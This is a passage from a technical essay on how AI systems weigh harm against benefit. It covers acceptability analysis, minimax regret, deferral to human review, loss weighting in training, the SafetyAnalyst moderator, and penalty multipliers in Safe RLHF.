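Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) treats the weight as random too. According to IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, it goes back to 1998 work by Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen. The analyst specifies one probability distribution for the benefits and harms and another for the weights, then repeatedly draws values from both, scores the options and ranks them. The output is the share of draws in which each option comes first, second and so on. The draws in which an option comes first also show which weights favour it, so people who disagree can see what weights each of their choices would require.

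An analyst can leave the weight open, and sometimes the result hardly depends on it. *Applying Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis to Comparative Benefit-Risk Assessment* (Tervonen, Naci and colleagues, 2015) compared statins and found that fluvastatin was likely to be the decision-maker's preferred drug however much preference information the analysis included. The choice was less clear in *A stochastic multicriteria model for evidence-based decision making in drug benefit-risk analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2011), where two antidepressants and a placebo each had advantages.

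*Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests SMAA and seven other methods on rimonabant. This weight-loss drug won European approval in 2006 and left the market in 2009 because of psychiatric side effects, including suicide. The researchers first used fixed weights, based on their own team members' ratings of each benefit and risk from 0 to 10. With the weights from physicians and regulators, a small adjustment changed which treatment came out ahead. With the weights from statisticians, who stood in for laypeople, the drug beat the placebo and moderate changes made little difference. The raters were too few, and too close to the study, to show what patients want, but their results show that how sensitive a verdict is to small changes in the weights can depend on whose values are used. E and colleagues preferred SMAA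 for handling uncertainty, partly because it can treat every combination of weights as equally likely.

"Equally likely" is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose a developer knows only that w should be between 2 and 10. The developer could spread the probability evenly over w, over its logarithm, or over the required chance of success, w/(1 + w). The last of these is also harm's share when the weights for benefit and harm add up to 1, which is how *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis to measure the value* defines the weights in SMAA. Elementary probability gives these results for the medicines question:

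| Probability spread evenly over | Answering wins, estimates exact | Answering wins, estimates uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| the weight w | 38% | 46% |
| the logarithm of w | 57% | 57% |
| the required chance of success | 69% | 65% |

A developer who picks whichever option wins more often would refuse under the first version and answer under the other two. The distribution over weights is a value judgement, even when it comes from a software default.

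Measurement error can also affect the weights through the scales. E and colleagues report that their SMAA model set the scale for each criterion from that criterion's 95% confidence interval. Suppose the scales for the medicines question run from zero to the top of each interval, which is 15.9 for benefit and 3.96 for harm. Equal weights on those scales amount to w = 4, so the assistant answers. If a better study halved the standard error for harm but left the estimate at 2, the harm scale would end at 2.98. Equal weights would then amount to w = 5.3 and the assistant would refuse, even though the estimated harm and everyone's values were the same. Fixing the scales before the data come in avoids this problem.

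### Minimax regret over a range of weights

A developer who can give a range for the weight w, but no probabilities within it, can use minimax regret, the method used earlier to choose a policy when trials left the amount of harm unknown. Here the weight is unknown instead. For each option, the developer finds the most it could fall short of the best option at any weight in the range, then picks the option for which this largest shortfall is smallest.

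For a single yes-or-no decision, this always gives the verdict at the midpoint of the range. Let w lie between a and b, with B and H as the expected benefit and harm. Suppose first that the break-even weight is inside the range. Acting is most regrettable at w = b, where it loses bH − B compared with refusing. Refusing is most regrettable at w = a, where it forgoes B − aH. Minimax regret therefore says to act if

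bH − B < B − aH,

which rearranges to

B − ((a + b)/2)H > 0.

If the break-even weight is outside the range, every weight in the range gives the same verdict, including the midpoint. That completes the proof.

With w between 2 and 10, the midpoint is 6. Answering the medicines question could lose up to 20 − 10 = 10 units and refusing could lose up to 10 − 4 = 6, so the assistant refuses. This calculation needs no simulation, but the result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the developer lowers the upper limit from 10 to 7, the midpoint falls to 4.5 and the assistant answers. Anyone who wants a stricter system therefore has an incentive to insist that some extreme weight is conceivable.

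The choice also depends on the unit in which regret is measured. The losses of 10 and 6 are in units of benefit. To convert them to units of harm, we divide each loss by the weight at which it occurs, so answering loses at most 10/10 = 1 and refusing at most 6/2 = 3. The assistant should now answer, and the verdict would change at a weight of 3.3, the harmonic mean of 2 and 10. Units of benefit suit a developer who knows how valuable the benefit is but is unsure how bad the harm is, while units of harm suit one who is unsure how valuable the benefit is. If the range comes from a disagreement between people, choosing a unit means deciding how to compare one person's loss with another's, which cannot be calculated from the numbers.

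The midpoint result does not extend to three or more options. Suppose the assistant can also give a partial answer, with a benefit of 6 and a harm of 1.1. If the only alternative is to refuse, the largest regret is 5 from the partial answer and 3.8 from refusing, so the assistant refuses. Adding the full answer, which is worth 6 at w = 2, raises the largest regret from refusing to 6 and leaves the partial answer's at 5. The assistant then switches to the partial answer because of an option it does not choose. Some people accept this as part of minimising regret, but a developer who uses the rule should expect the assistant's choice to depend on which alternatives the system lists.

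### When better information is worth more than a better weight

All these methods take the current estimates as given. Near the break-even point, it may be more useful to improve them. The value of information is how much of the expected loss from deciding now it would remove. If the estimated margin is m and its uncertainty is normal with standard deviation s, the unit normal loss integral gives the value of learning the true margin as

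s × (φ(z) − zΦ(−z)), where z = |m|/s

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Using the part of s that comes from one quantity gives the value of learning that quantity alone. The table applies this to the medicines question, in units of benefit.

| Weight w | Learning benefit and harm | Learning harm only | Learning benefit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
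| 5 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

At w = 5, the estimated benefit equals the weighted estimate of harm, so adjusting the weight gains nothing by the developer's own standards. Knowing the exact harm and benefit is worth more at this weight than at any other in the table. The weight also determines which quantity is more useful to measure. At w = 3, the two estimates contribute equally to the uncertainty, and at larger weights a study of harm is worth more than a study of benefit.

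Real studies leave some uncertainty. A study that halved both standard errors would be worth about 2.0 units per answer at w = 5 and 0.26 at w = 3, and one study can inform thousands of answers.

The developer can also study the weight, for instance by asking the people affected. If every weight between 2 and 10 is equally likely, learning the right one would be worth about 1.1 units for the medicines question, and learning the true benefit and harm would be worth about 1.8. This calculation assumes that people could discover the right weight, which is reasonable when the question is what patients want and harder to defend when people disagree about morals. CIOMS advises asking patients when benefits and risks are finely balanced and patients' views differ a great deal. If users want different weights, the developer may not need a single one.

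An AI system often has no time for a study but can refer a case to a person. A deferral band is the range of estimated margins within which it does so. If the time and delay of a review reduce the benefit by c units, the system should refer a case when the reviewer's information is worth more than c. If the reviewer finds the true margin and c is 0.5, then with the standard errors from the medicines example, the band covers estimated margins within about 3.4 of zero at w = 3 and within about 13 at w = 10. The assistant would answer the medicines question on its own at w = 3, where the estimated margin is 4, and refer it at w = 10, where the estimated margin is −10. A developer who raises the weight on harm should therefore plan for more referrals.

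Referring every case whose chance of being worthwhile falls between, say, 20% and 80% would be simpler, but it would give trivial cases as much attention as serious ones. A question with a tenth of the medicines question's benefit, harm and standard errors has the same chance of being worthwhile, yet at w = 5 a perfect review of it gains only 0.23 units, too little to justify the review. A review also gains less when the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the system, and nothing if the reviewer repeats the system's errors.

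Referral also involves a trade-off. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests a model that decides which tissue samples to send for expert review or further tests. A referral threshold of 5% implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a threshold of 30% implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad. On a dataset of 569 samples, the model did better than referring every sample or none over most of that range. Someone still has to choose a threshold, but one of the possible errors is now an unnecessary review, and its expense and delay are easier to estimate than the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

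Reviewers who agree on the facts may still weight harm differently. A developer who wants consistent decisions can ask them only to estimate the benefit and the harm, and let the system apply the weight.

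## Applying the weight during training or after it

Reviewers who estimate benefit and harm but leave the weight to the system keep questions of fact separate from questions of value. A developer can keep the same separation by training a model to predict probabilities as accurately as possible, then applying the weight to its predictions. Alternatively, the developer can build the weight into training, so that more harmful errors have more influence on what the model learns. In some experiments, weighting the errors during training made predictions worse, even by the weighted standard used in training.

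### The two designs

A model learns by adjusting its internal settings to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and outputs a probability p that the patient has pneumonia. A common loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p for a patient who has pneumonia and −ln(1 − p) for one who does not. If missing a case is w times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can multiply the loss for pneumonia patients by w. For a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is q, the output that minimises the expected loss is then

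p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If the model is trained with a weight of w = 99, it should output 50% for a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia and 92% for a patient with a 10% chance. A doctor who treats patients when the output is at least 50% therefore treats everyone whose true chance is at least 1%. If the model is trained without the weight, it should output the true chance, q, and the doctor applies the weight afterward by treating everyone whose output is at least 1/(1 + w), which is also 1%.

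The two designs can lead to different decisions only when the model learns patients' true chances imperfectly. Weighting after training lets the developer change w without retraining the model. Doing both is a mistake because the weights multiply. A doctor who applies the 1% threshold to a model trained at w = 99 has an effective weight of 99 × 99 = 9,801, and treats anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of pneumonia.

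### The X-ray and photograph experiments

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the designs on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of fourteen conditions or with no finding. In their main test, an error on a pneumonia image counted 99 times as much as an error on any other image. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. The researchers trained a neural network five times with each design, for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and measured the weighted loss on separate test images after each epoch. Before scoring the unweighted model, they converted its predictions with a version of the formula above that handles more than two labels.

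Weighting after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighting during training at every epoch of every run. The loss at each run's best epoch averaged 0.749 for weighting after training and 0.805 for weighting during it. Autor and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other chest conditions. They also repeated it with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, using a different kind of network and putting the weight on the label that was hardest to recognise.

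| Label weighted 99 to 1 | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
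| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five runs that applied the weight after training had a lower loss than the best run that applied it during training. The last column shows a score for the final classifications, with more credit for correct ones on the weighted label. Gains in this column are smaller because a better probability changes a classification only if it crosses a threshold. The loss for cats fell by 27%, but it was already close to zero, and the classification score rose only from 0.988 to 0.989.

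The pneumonia result rests on few test cases, only about 55 if pneumonia was as common in the test images as in the training images. Repeating the training shows how much the result varies with randomness in training, but not how much it depends on which patients were in the test set. Choosing each run's best epoch on the test images makes both losses look slightly too low, although this can't explain a lead that held at every epoch.

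### How a weight can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the model's task into learning from the image how likely each condition is and choosing an output based on those estimates. A weighted loss gives the right output for any given set of estimates, but the weights also determine how much the loss falls when the model learns more. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so a distinction that barely changes the loss has little influence on the model.

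At w = 99, the best output is 99% for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 99.7% for a patient with an 80% chance. Learning to tell these patients apart hardly changes the output, so it hardly changes the loss. If only errors on pneumonia patients count, the model can minimize its loss by outputting 100% for everyone, without using the X-ray.

The next table applies this to groups of patients whom the model cannot yet tell apart. In each row, learning would split the group into two halves with different risks. The two weights are scaled to average 1, so neither design benefits from larger weights.

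| Risk before learning | Risks after learning | Fall in unweighted loss | Fall in loss at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% and 80% | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 5% and 15% | 0.0145 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.0050 | 0.0057 |

For the first group, the weighted loss rewards learning only about a twenty-third as much as the unweighted loss, but near the 1% threshold it rewards learning slightly more. Autor and colleagues also notice this, and say that weighted training might work best where the early stages of learning are very easy. Making both weights larger would not help, because developers would normally compensate with smaller adjustments at each step.

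This account is plausible but incomplete. A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 1% does not need to distinguish a 20% risk from an 80% risk, so the weighted loss should give that distinction little importance. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a model trained on the weighted loss could not do worse on that loss than a model of the same kind trained on another. Its worse predictions must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training. Perhaps the visual patterns that separate obvious cases also help with doubtful ones, and the weighted model learns them more slowly. The experiments show that its predictions are worse but do not establish that this is the reason.

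Noise may explain some of the difference. Pneumonia images make up 0.3% of the data but, with a weight of 99, carry 23% of the total weight. A weighted average over this data is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 5.5% as many images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from statistics, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that the unweighted model should then do better even without correction, whereas its uncorrected predictions did worse than the weighted model's. But the uncorrected model was trained for a different objective, so it could do worse on the weighted loss even if it had learned more. Noise and weakened learning could both contribute, and a developer would respond to either by weighting after training.

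### When the result may not carry over

Most harm-benefit rules are used to decide between acting and refraining, and the evidence of damage is weaker for such two-way decisions. In earlier work, three of the four researchers trained a model only to classify X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. They found a statistically significant difference between the designs but considered it economically small.

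A weight of 99 is also high. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) rates a missed case of syphilis as 10 to 100 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment and uses 30 as a representative figure. The only other weights Autor and colleagues tested made rare and common conditions count equally, and with those, applying the weight after training reduced the loss by 3.7%. They did not test a moderate weight such as 3 or 10, which would distort the reward for learning much less than 99 does.

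Earlier research on cost-sensitive learning, the study of prediction when some errors are worse than others, already tended to favour applying the weight after training. In a 2001 passage quoted by *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), Charles Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decisions from the predicted probabilities. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, compared the designs on nine datasets. Weighting errors when making decisions was generally more effective than weighting them during training, and more effective than doing both. Neither work showed that weighting during training does damage. Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show this.

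In other comparisons, the designs differ little. In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighted and unweighted models of drug-induced liver injury were both 70% accurate. The weighted model was slightly more accurate when each class counted equally (66% against 65%), and the unweighted model was slightly better calibrated.

Weighting in training can be better when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that applying a threshold to an unweighted model is the best approach if the model can represent those probabilities and there are enough data. If the model can't represent them, this approach is no longer the best, and the best model depends on the weight.

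Suppose there are three equal-sized groups of patients, with a 0.1%, 10% and 50% chance of disease, and the model can only sort patients into two categories. Unweighted cross-entropy is lowest when the model separates the 50% group from the other two. Those two then share an average risk of about 5%, so at w = 99 the doctor treats everyone. With a weight of 99 in the loss, the model instead separates the 0.1% group, and the doctor can leave those patients untreated. This trade-off does not arise if the model is flexible enough to represent all three groups.

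Applying the weight after training also requires calibrated probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should treat patients whose chance of disease is above one third, rather than one half. An overconfident model estimates a 23% chance for a patient whose actual chance is 40%. The doctor would wrongly leave this patient untreated even at the lower threshold.

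Researchers in operations management, who plan things like delivery routes, have often found it useful to train models on the quality of the final decision. An ordinary loss penalises an error in a predicted travel time even when the error does no damage because the chosen route stays the same. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a loss based on the quality of the decision. According to the review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019), this improved decisions in route, assignment and investment problems. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) also describes such methods as effective, but notes that they often require solving the planning problem repeatedly during training.

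*Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* found that even there, models trained only on the decision-based loss did not consistently make the best decisions. Well-tuned models learned much the same patterns with either loss, and the choice of loss mainly affected the biases, the constants added inside the network. Weighting a two-way prediction after training also adds a constant, ln w, to its log odds. If learned patterns are usually this similar, the damage Autor and colleagues found may be limited to extreme weights or difficult tasks.

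Applying the weight after training is the better starting point for a flexible model with calibrated probabilities. A developer with a small or restricted model has more reason to train both versions and compare their decisions on new data.

### A moderation system that separates the stages

SafetyAnalyst, the moderation system built by Li and colleagues, applies its weights after two small language models have listed the possible effects of answering a request, one covering harms and the other benefits. The models name the people or groups affected, the actions that might affect them, and the effects of each action. They rate each effect's likelihood (under 30%, 30% to 70%, or over 70%) and its severity on a four-level scale, and they label whether it is immediate. Li and colleagues trained the models on 18.5 million such details, which larger language models had generated from about 19,000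 prompts.

A formula with 28 weights then combines the lists. The weight of a harmful effect is the product of four numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the type of action, likelihood, severity and immediacy. Beneficial effects count as negative and have a further discount. The system adds up the effects and classifies the request as unsafe if the total is above zero. Li and colleagues fitted the 28 weights to 500 prompts, half labelled harmful and half harmless.

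The paper's example is a question about how phishing scams work. The largest harm weight is 0.21, for social damage to people at risk of being deceived, and the main benefits, such as better security training, have weights of 0.13 each. The total over all effects is −0.05, so the request narrowly counts as safe. A company that worried more about financial losses could raise the weight on them and block the request without retraining either language model.

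The separation also shows where a mistake came from. SafetyAnalyst failed on a request to persuade parents to feed honey to babies under a year old, because its list of harms left out the physical danger to the babies, an omission that changing the weights would not have fixed.

SafetyAnalyst averaged 0.81 on F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The best rival moderation system, WildGuard, scored just under 0.72, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 0.82. But this average is a poor measure of how well SafetyAnalyst balances harm against benefit, because about 90% of the test prompts came from collections that contain only harmful prompts, where a system that flagged everything would score a perfect 1. On the one test that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, WildGuard did better, scoring 0.92 to SafetyAnalyst's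 0.91 on plain prompts and 0.86 to 0.80 on disguised ones. SafetyAnalyst was also slower, at 6.1 seconds per prompt compared with 0.2.

### What a fitted weight measures

The phishing example conflicts with reading SafetyAnalyst's relative weight of 7.59% on benefits, or a w of about 13, as a moral exchange rate. Each main benefit in the example weighs 0.13, and the largest harm only 0.21. If 7.59% were simply the discount on benefits, and every other factor were at most 1, no benefit could weigh more than 0.076. The 7.59% and the weights in the example must therefore measure somewhat different things.

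The fitting procedure selects weights that reproduce the labels, and the listed benefits help little with that. Multiplying the paper's averages together gives about 210 harmful effects listed by SafetyAnalyst for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one, compared with about 205 and 185 beneficial effects. Any fit to these labels would rely mostly on the harms, even if the people who wrote the labels valued benefits highly. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the features of the benefits, F1 on plain prompts fell only from 90.9% to 89.9%, while shuffling the features of the harms lowered it to 78.6%. If benefits affect the predictions so little, 500 labels are unlikely to determine their weight precisely.

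The fitted weight also depends on how many harms and benefits a model lists. If a model named every benefit twice, halving the weight on benefits would give the same totals. Among the larger models that supplied the training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed about 1.8 benefits per harm for harmful prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro listed about one. Switching from one to the other could therefore change the fitted weight without any change in values.

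Errors in the lists also affect the fitted weights. As in the breeders' indices, the best coefficient on a noisy measurement depends on both the value of what is measured and the reliability of the measurement. The human reviewers found the stated severity reasonable for 70% of SafetyAnalyst's harms and 60% of its benefits, and the stated likelihood reasonable for 73% of harms and 66% of benefits. If the benefit estimates are less reliable, a good fit would give them less weight for that reason alone.

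The other fitted weights are even harder to interpret as values. Defamation received the highest weight of any harmful action, above harm to children and self-harm. The three highest severity levels received equal weight, although the lowest of them covers reversible effects and the highest covers irreversible catastrophes. Few people would defend either result as a moral judgement. Both make more sense as accidents of which prompts the dataset contained and how they were labelled.

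Li and colleagues suspect that the labels underrepresent the benefits of helpful answers. Someone who labels a prompt as harmful or harmless may never consider what the user would lose if the AI refused. Different labels could therefore produce a different weight on benefits, even if the labelers had the same values.

A developer could set the benefit weight in SafetyAnalyst by hand, but that weight also helps determine how much listed harm a request needs before the system blocks it, because the formula has no constant term and its cut-off is fixed at zero. Raising the weight to give benefits more importance would loosen the standard for every request with a long list of benefits, including harmful requests. Adding a constant to the formula would let the developer adjust overall strictness separately. To learn what people think the weight should be, the developer could show them cases with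 the harms and benefits already stated, so that their answers would not depend on what the language models had listed.

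## Fixed and adjustable harm penalties in language-model training

SafetyAnalyst applies its weights to requests. A developer can also build a harm weight into the training of the language model that writes the answers, by using reinforcement learning to favour answers with a high value of

r − λc.

Here r is a reward model's score for helpfulness, c is a cost model's score for harmfulness, and λ corresponds to the trade-off weight w. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Training favours the detailed answer if λ is below 0.5 and the cautious one if λ is above 0.5.

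Choosing λ in advance is hard because the two scores have no common unit. Both models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people rank the answers. A gap of 1 in cost means about 73% of people would call the higher-scoring answer more harmful. The gap is 3.9 if 98% agree that an insult is worse than a polite reply, but only 0.4 if 60% agree that one bomb recipe is more dangerous than another, even though the bomb recipes could do far more harm.

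### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

Developers can avoid choosing λ by setting a limit on the model's average harm score and adjusting λ during training until the model meets it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The cost model, which produced the harm scores, learned from both the safety labels and the harmlessness rankings. The labels pushed scores for unsafe answers above zero and scores for safe answers below zero.

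Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to require a cost of zero or less for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can then make up for harmful ones. If the limit is 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

After each training step, the multiplier changes according to

new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit),

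where α sets the speed. In the first of three rounds, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost stayed 2 units above the limit, λ would double after about 25 steps and pass 10 after about 21 more. If it stayed 2 units below, λ would take about 50 steps to halve. The rule therefore corrects excess harm faster than excess caution.

The training step also divides the objective by 1 + λ, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, cost has 90% of the total weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that handle images as well as text.

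This method sets λ during training, so its value depends on the prompts as well as the limit. Adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers raises the average harm score, which raises λ and therefore the penalty on answers to ordinary questions.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human ratings of helpfulness also improved. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human rankings and newly trained reward and cost models, and the last two rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks.

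Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training models with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 and having GPT-4 judge their answers. Training with the two smallest or three largest values improved performance on one goal at the expense of the other. The models trained at 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the model with an adjustable multiplier.

This is weaker evidence for adjusting λ than it appears. In the ideal case, the multiplier settles at some value λ\*, and a model trained from the start with λ fixed at λ\* would do equally well. The adjustable multiplier may have done better because none of the seven fixed values was close enough to λ\*, or because changing λ during training helped the model learn. Training another model with λ fixed at the value where the multiplier settled would help distinguish these explanations.

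### A fixed penalty that applies only above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but fix the penalty. Their objective is

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d),

where d is the limit. A model within the limit pays no penalty, so it gains nothing from becoming even safer.

They prove that if no answer's reward is larger than Rmax in size and λ is at least Rmax/ε, the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. If it exceeded the limit by more, its penalty would be larger than λε, which is at least Rmax, so its total score would be negative. The best model within the limit has no penalty, so its score is its average reward. If that reward is zero or more, this model scores higher than the supposed best one, which is a contradiction.

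But the theorem allows negative rewards, so the best permitted model could have an average reward as low as −Rmax. Without the extra assumption, the proof requires λ to be at least 2Rmax/ε. For rewards between −5 and 5 and an allowed excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100 instead of 50.

In the ideal case, a much smaller penalty is enough. At the limit d, a model can gain at most λ\* units of reward for each extra unit of average cost. If the penalty λ for each unit above the limit is greater than λ\*, exceeding the limit always lowers the model's total score, so the best model stays within it exactly. Raising λ further does not change which model is best. The developer's judgement about how much harm to accept then affects the result only through d.

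Pandit and colleagues found that λ mattered more than this in practice. When λ was adjusted between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) exceeded the limit. When λ was fixed at 30, every answer fell below the limit, but the answers were much less helpful. Because both the size of the penalty and whether it was adjustable changed, it is unclear which caused the difference.

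Noise could explain part of the loss of helpfulness. Training estimates the true average cost from a batch of answers, so the penalty sometimes applies to a model that is within the limit. Suppose λ\* is 1. Training then settles roughly where the penalty applies in 1/λ of the batches, because the effects of reward and cost balance there. The true average is 0.4 standard errors below the limit at λ = 3 and 1.8 standard errors below it at λ = 30. The difference is small if the batches are large. A penalty of 30 also makes training unsteady, since cost has 30 times the weight of reward in some steps and no weight in the rest.

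Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the penalty, and tested each change separately. Human reviewers judged the answers:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| new | adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| new | fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

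The new penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11, but together they raised it by 30. This suggests that strict enforcement helps most when the cost model is accurate. The test prompts came from the collection the team built for its cost model, which probably favoured that model. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full new method's answers to Safe RLHF's 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half.

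### Do pairwise rankings make safe answers look unsafe?

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model because they believe that learning from pairs has a structural flaw. When people compare two harmless answers, they have to rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost. With K answers there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K safety labels, so the rankings might outweigh the labels. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and a second safe answer is always ranked as more harmful. With five answers, there are two rankings for every label, and the second answer's best-fitting cost is about 0.1, which marks it as unsafe because it is above zero.

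The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. In that loss, every comparison includes the safety labels of both answers, so an answer's label counts as often as its rankings do. With one ranking per label, the second answer's best-fitting cost is about −0.45, which classifies the answer as safe. This cost stays below zero whenever the first answer's cost is negative.

Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. Their own model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels from the same data, wrongly flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. The two papers may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs. A cost model that ranked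 answers well but scored them all too high would also produce this pattern.

### Errors that a multiplier cannot repair

Adding the same amount to every answer's cost has no effect when λ is fixed, because training only compares answers with each other. If training must instead keep the average cost below a fixed limit, the same shift changes how strict that limit is.

Suppose the cost model understates the harm of every answer by b. The measured cost is then the true cost minus b, and the constraint

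true cost − b ≤ d

permits a true cost of up to d + b. This holds whatever the multiplier. Raising λ from 3 to 300 makes the model meet the limit on measured cost more reliably, and the true cost can still be b too high. The bound that Pandit and colleagues prove also concerns measured cost, so it allows a true average cost of d + ε + b.

If a scale error makes measured harm k times true harm, a fixed coefficient λ gives true harm an effective weight of kλ. If training instead limits measured harm to d, it permits true harm of up to d/k. When d is zero, the scale error makes no difference, because the adjustable multiplier compensates for it.

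| Error in the cost model | With a fixed λ | With a limit d on average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every score too low by b | no effect | true cost of up to d + b |
| Every score k times the true cost | effective weight of kλ | true cost of up to d/k |

In practice, b differs from one kind of answer to another, so it also distorts training with a fixed coefficient. If the cost model underestimates the harm in a certain kind of answer by 1 unit, the reward for that kind is too high by λ.

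The remedy is to measure b and lower the limit to d − b. In one check, the new cost model passed 898 of 1,000 answers written by the language model trained against it, and a human expert judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. At that rate, about one in sixteen answers could be unsafe even if all of them passed the cost model. The check has to use answers from the trained model and be repeated as training continues, because training makes the model more likely to give answers whose harm the cost model underrates. Dai and colleagues did something similar by collecting new labels in each round. They also lowered the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, which would offset an understatement of up to 3 units.

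### Mistakes in the labels

The cost model can inherit errors from its training labels. Suppose people miss 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A cost model that learns these labels perfectly will predict

measured chance of harm = 0.05 + 0.75 × true chance of harm.

The errors both shift and shrink the measured harm scores. As a result, a 10% limit on measured harm permits only 6.7% true harm, while a 50% limit permits 60%. A fixed λ of 3 places an effective weight of 2.25 on true harm.

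Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CleanRM* that error rates vary from one answer to the next, whereas most correction methods assume a single rate. For instance, if people miss 50% of harmful answers about privacy, λ = 3 acts as 1.35 on that subject and 2.25 elsewhere. No single multiplier can correct both weights, and training will penalize harm less where the labels are worse.

Error rates generally cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of carefully checked labels. They train a second model to predict the error rates for each answer so that the corrected data resemble the checked data as closely as possible. With the rates above, a "harmful" label becomes (1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 1.27 and a "harmless" one becomes −0.07. These values average exactly 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. Their spread is a third larger than that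 of the original labels, so the correction removes the bias but adds random noise. Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss and prove that the result is unbiased if the error rates are right. They report that their method beat other ways of handling noisy labels and led to better language models.

Relying on a small checked set assumes that each answer has one true label. The 66.5% agreement on safety among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers is consistent with a true ranking that each worker gets wrong about 21% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. But the workers could also be making no mistakes and disagreeing about what counts as harmful, in which case the choice of who checks the small set determines whose view of harm the cost model learns.

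### Multipliers that swing near the limit

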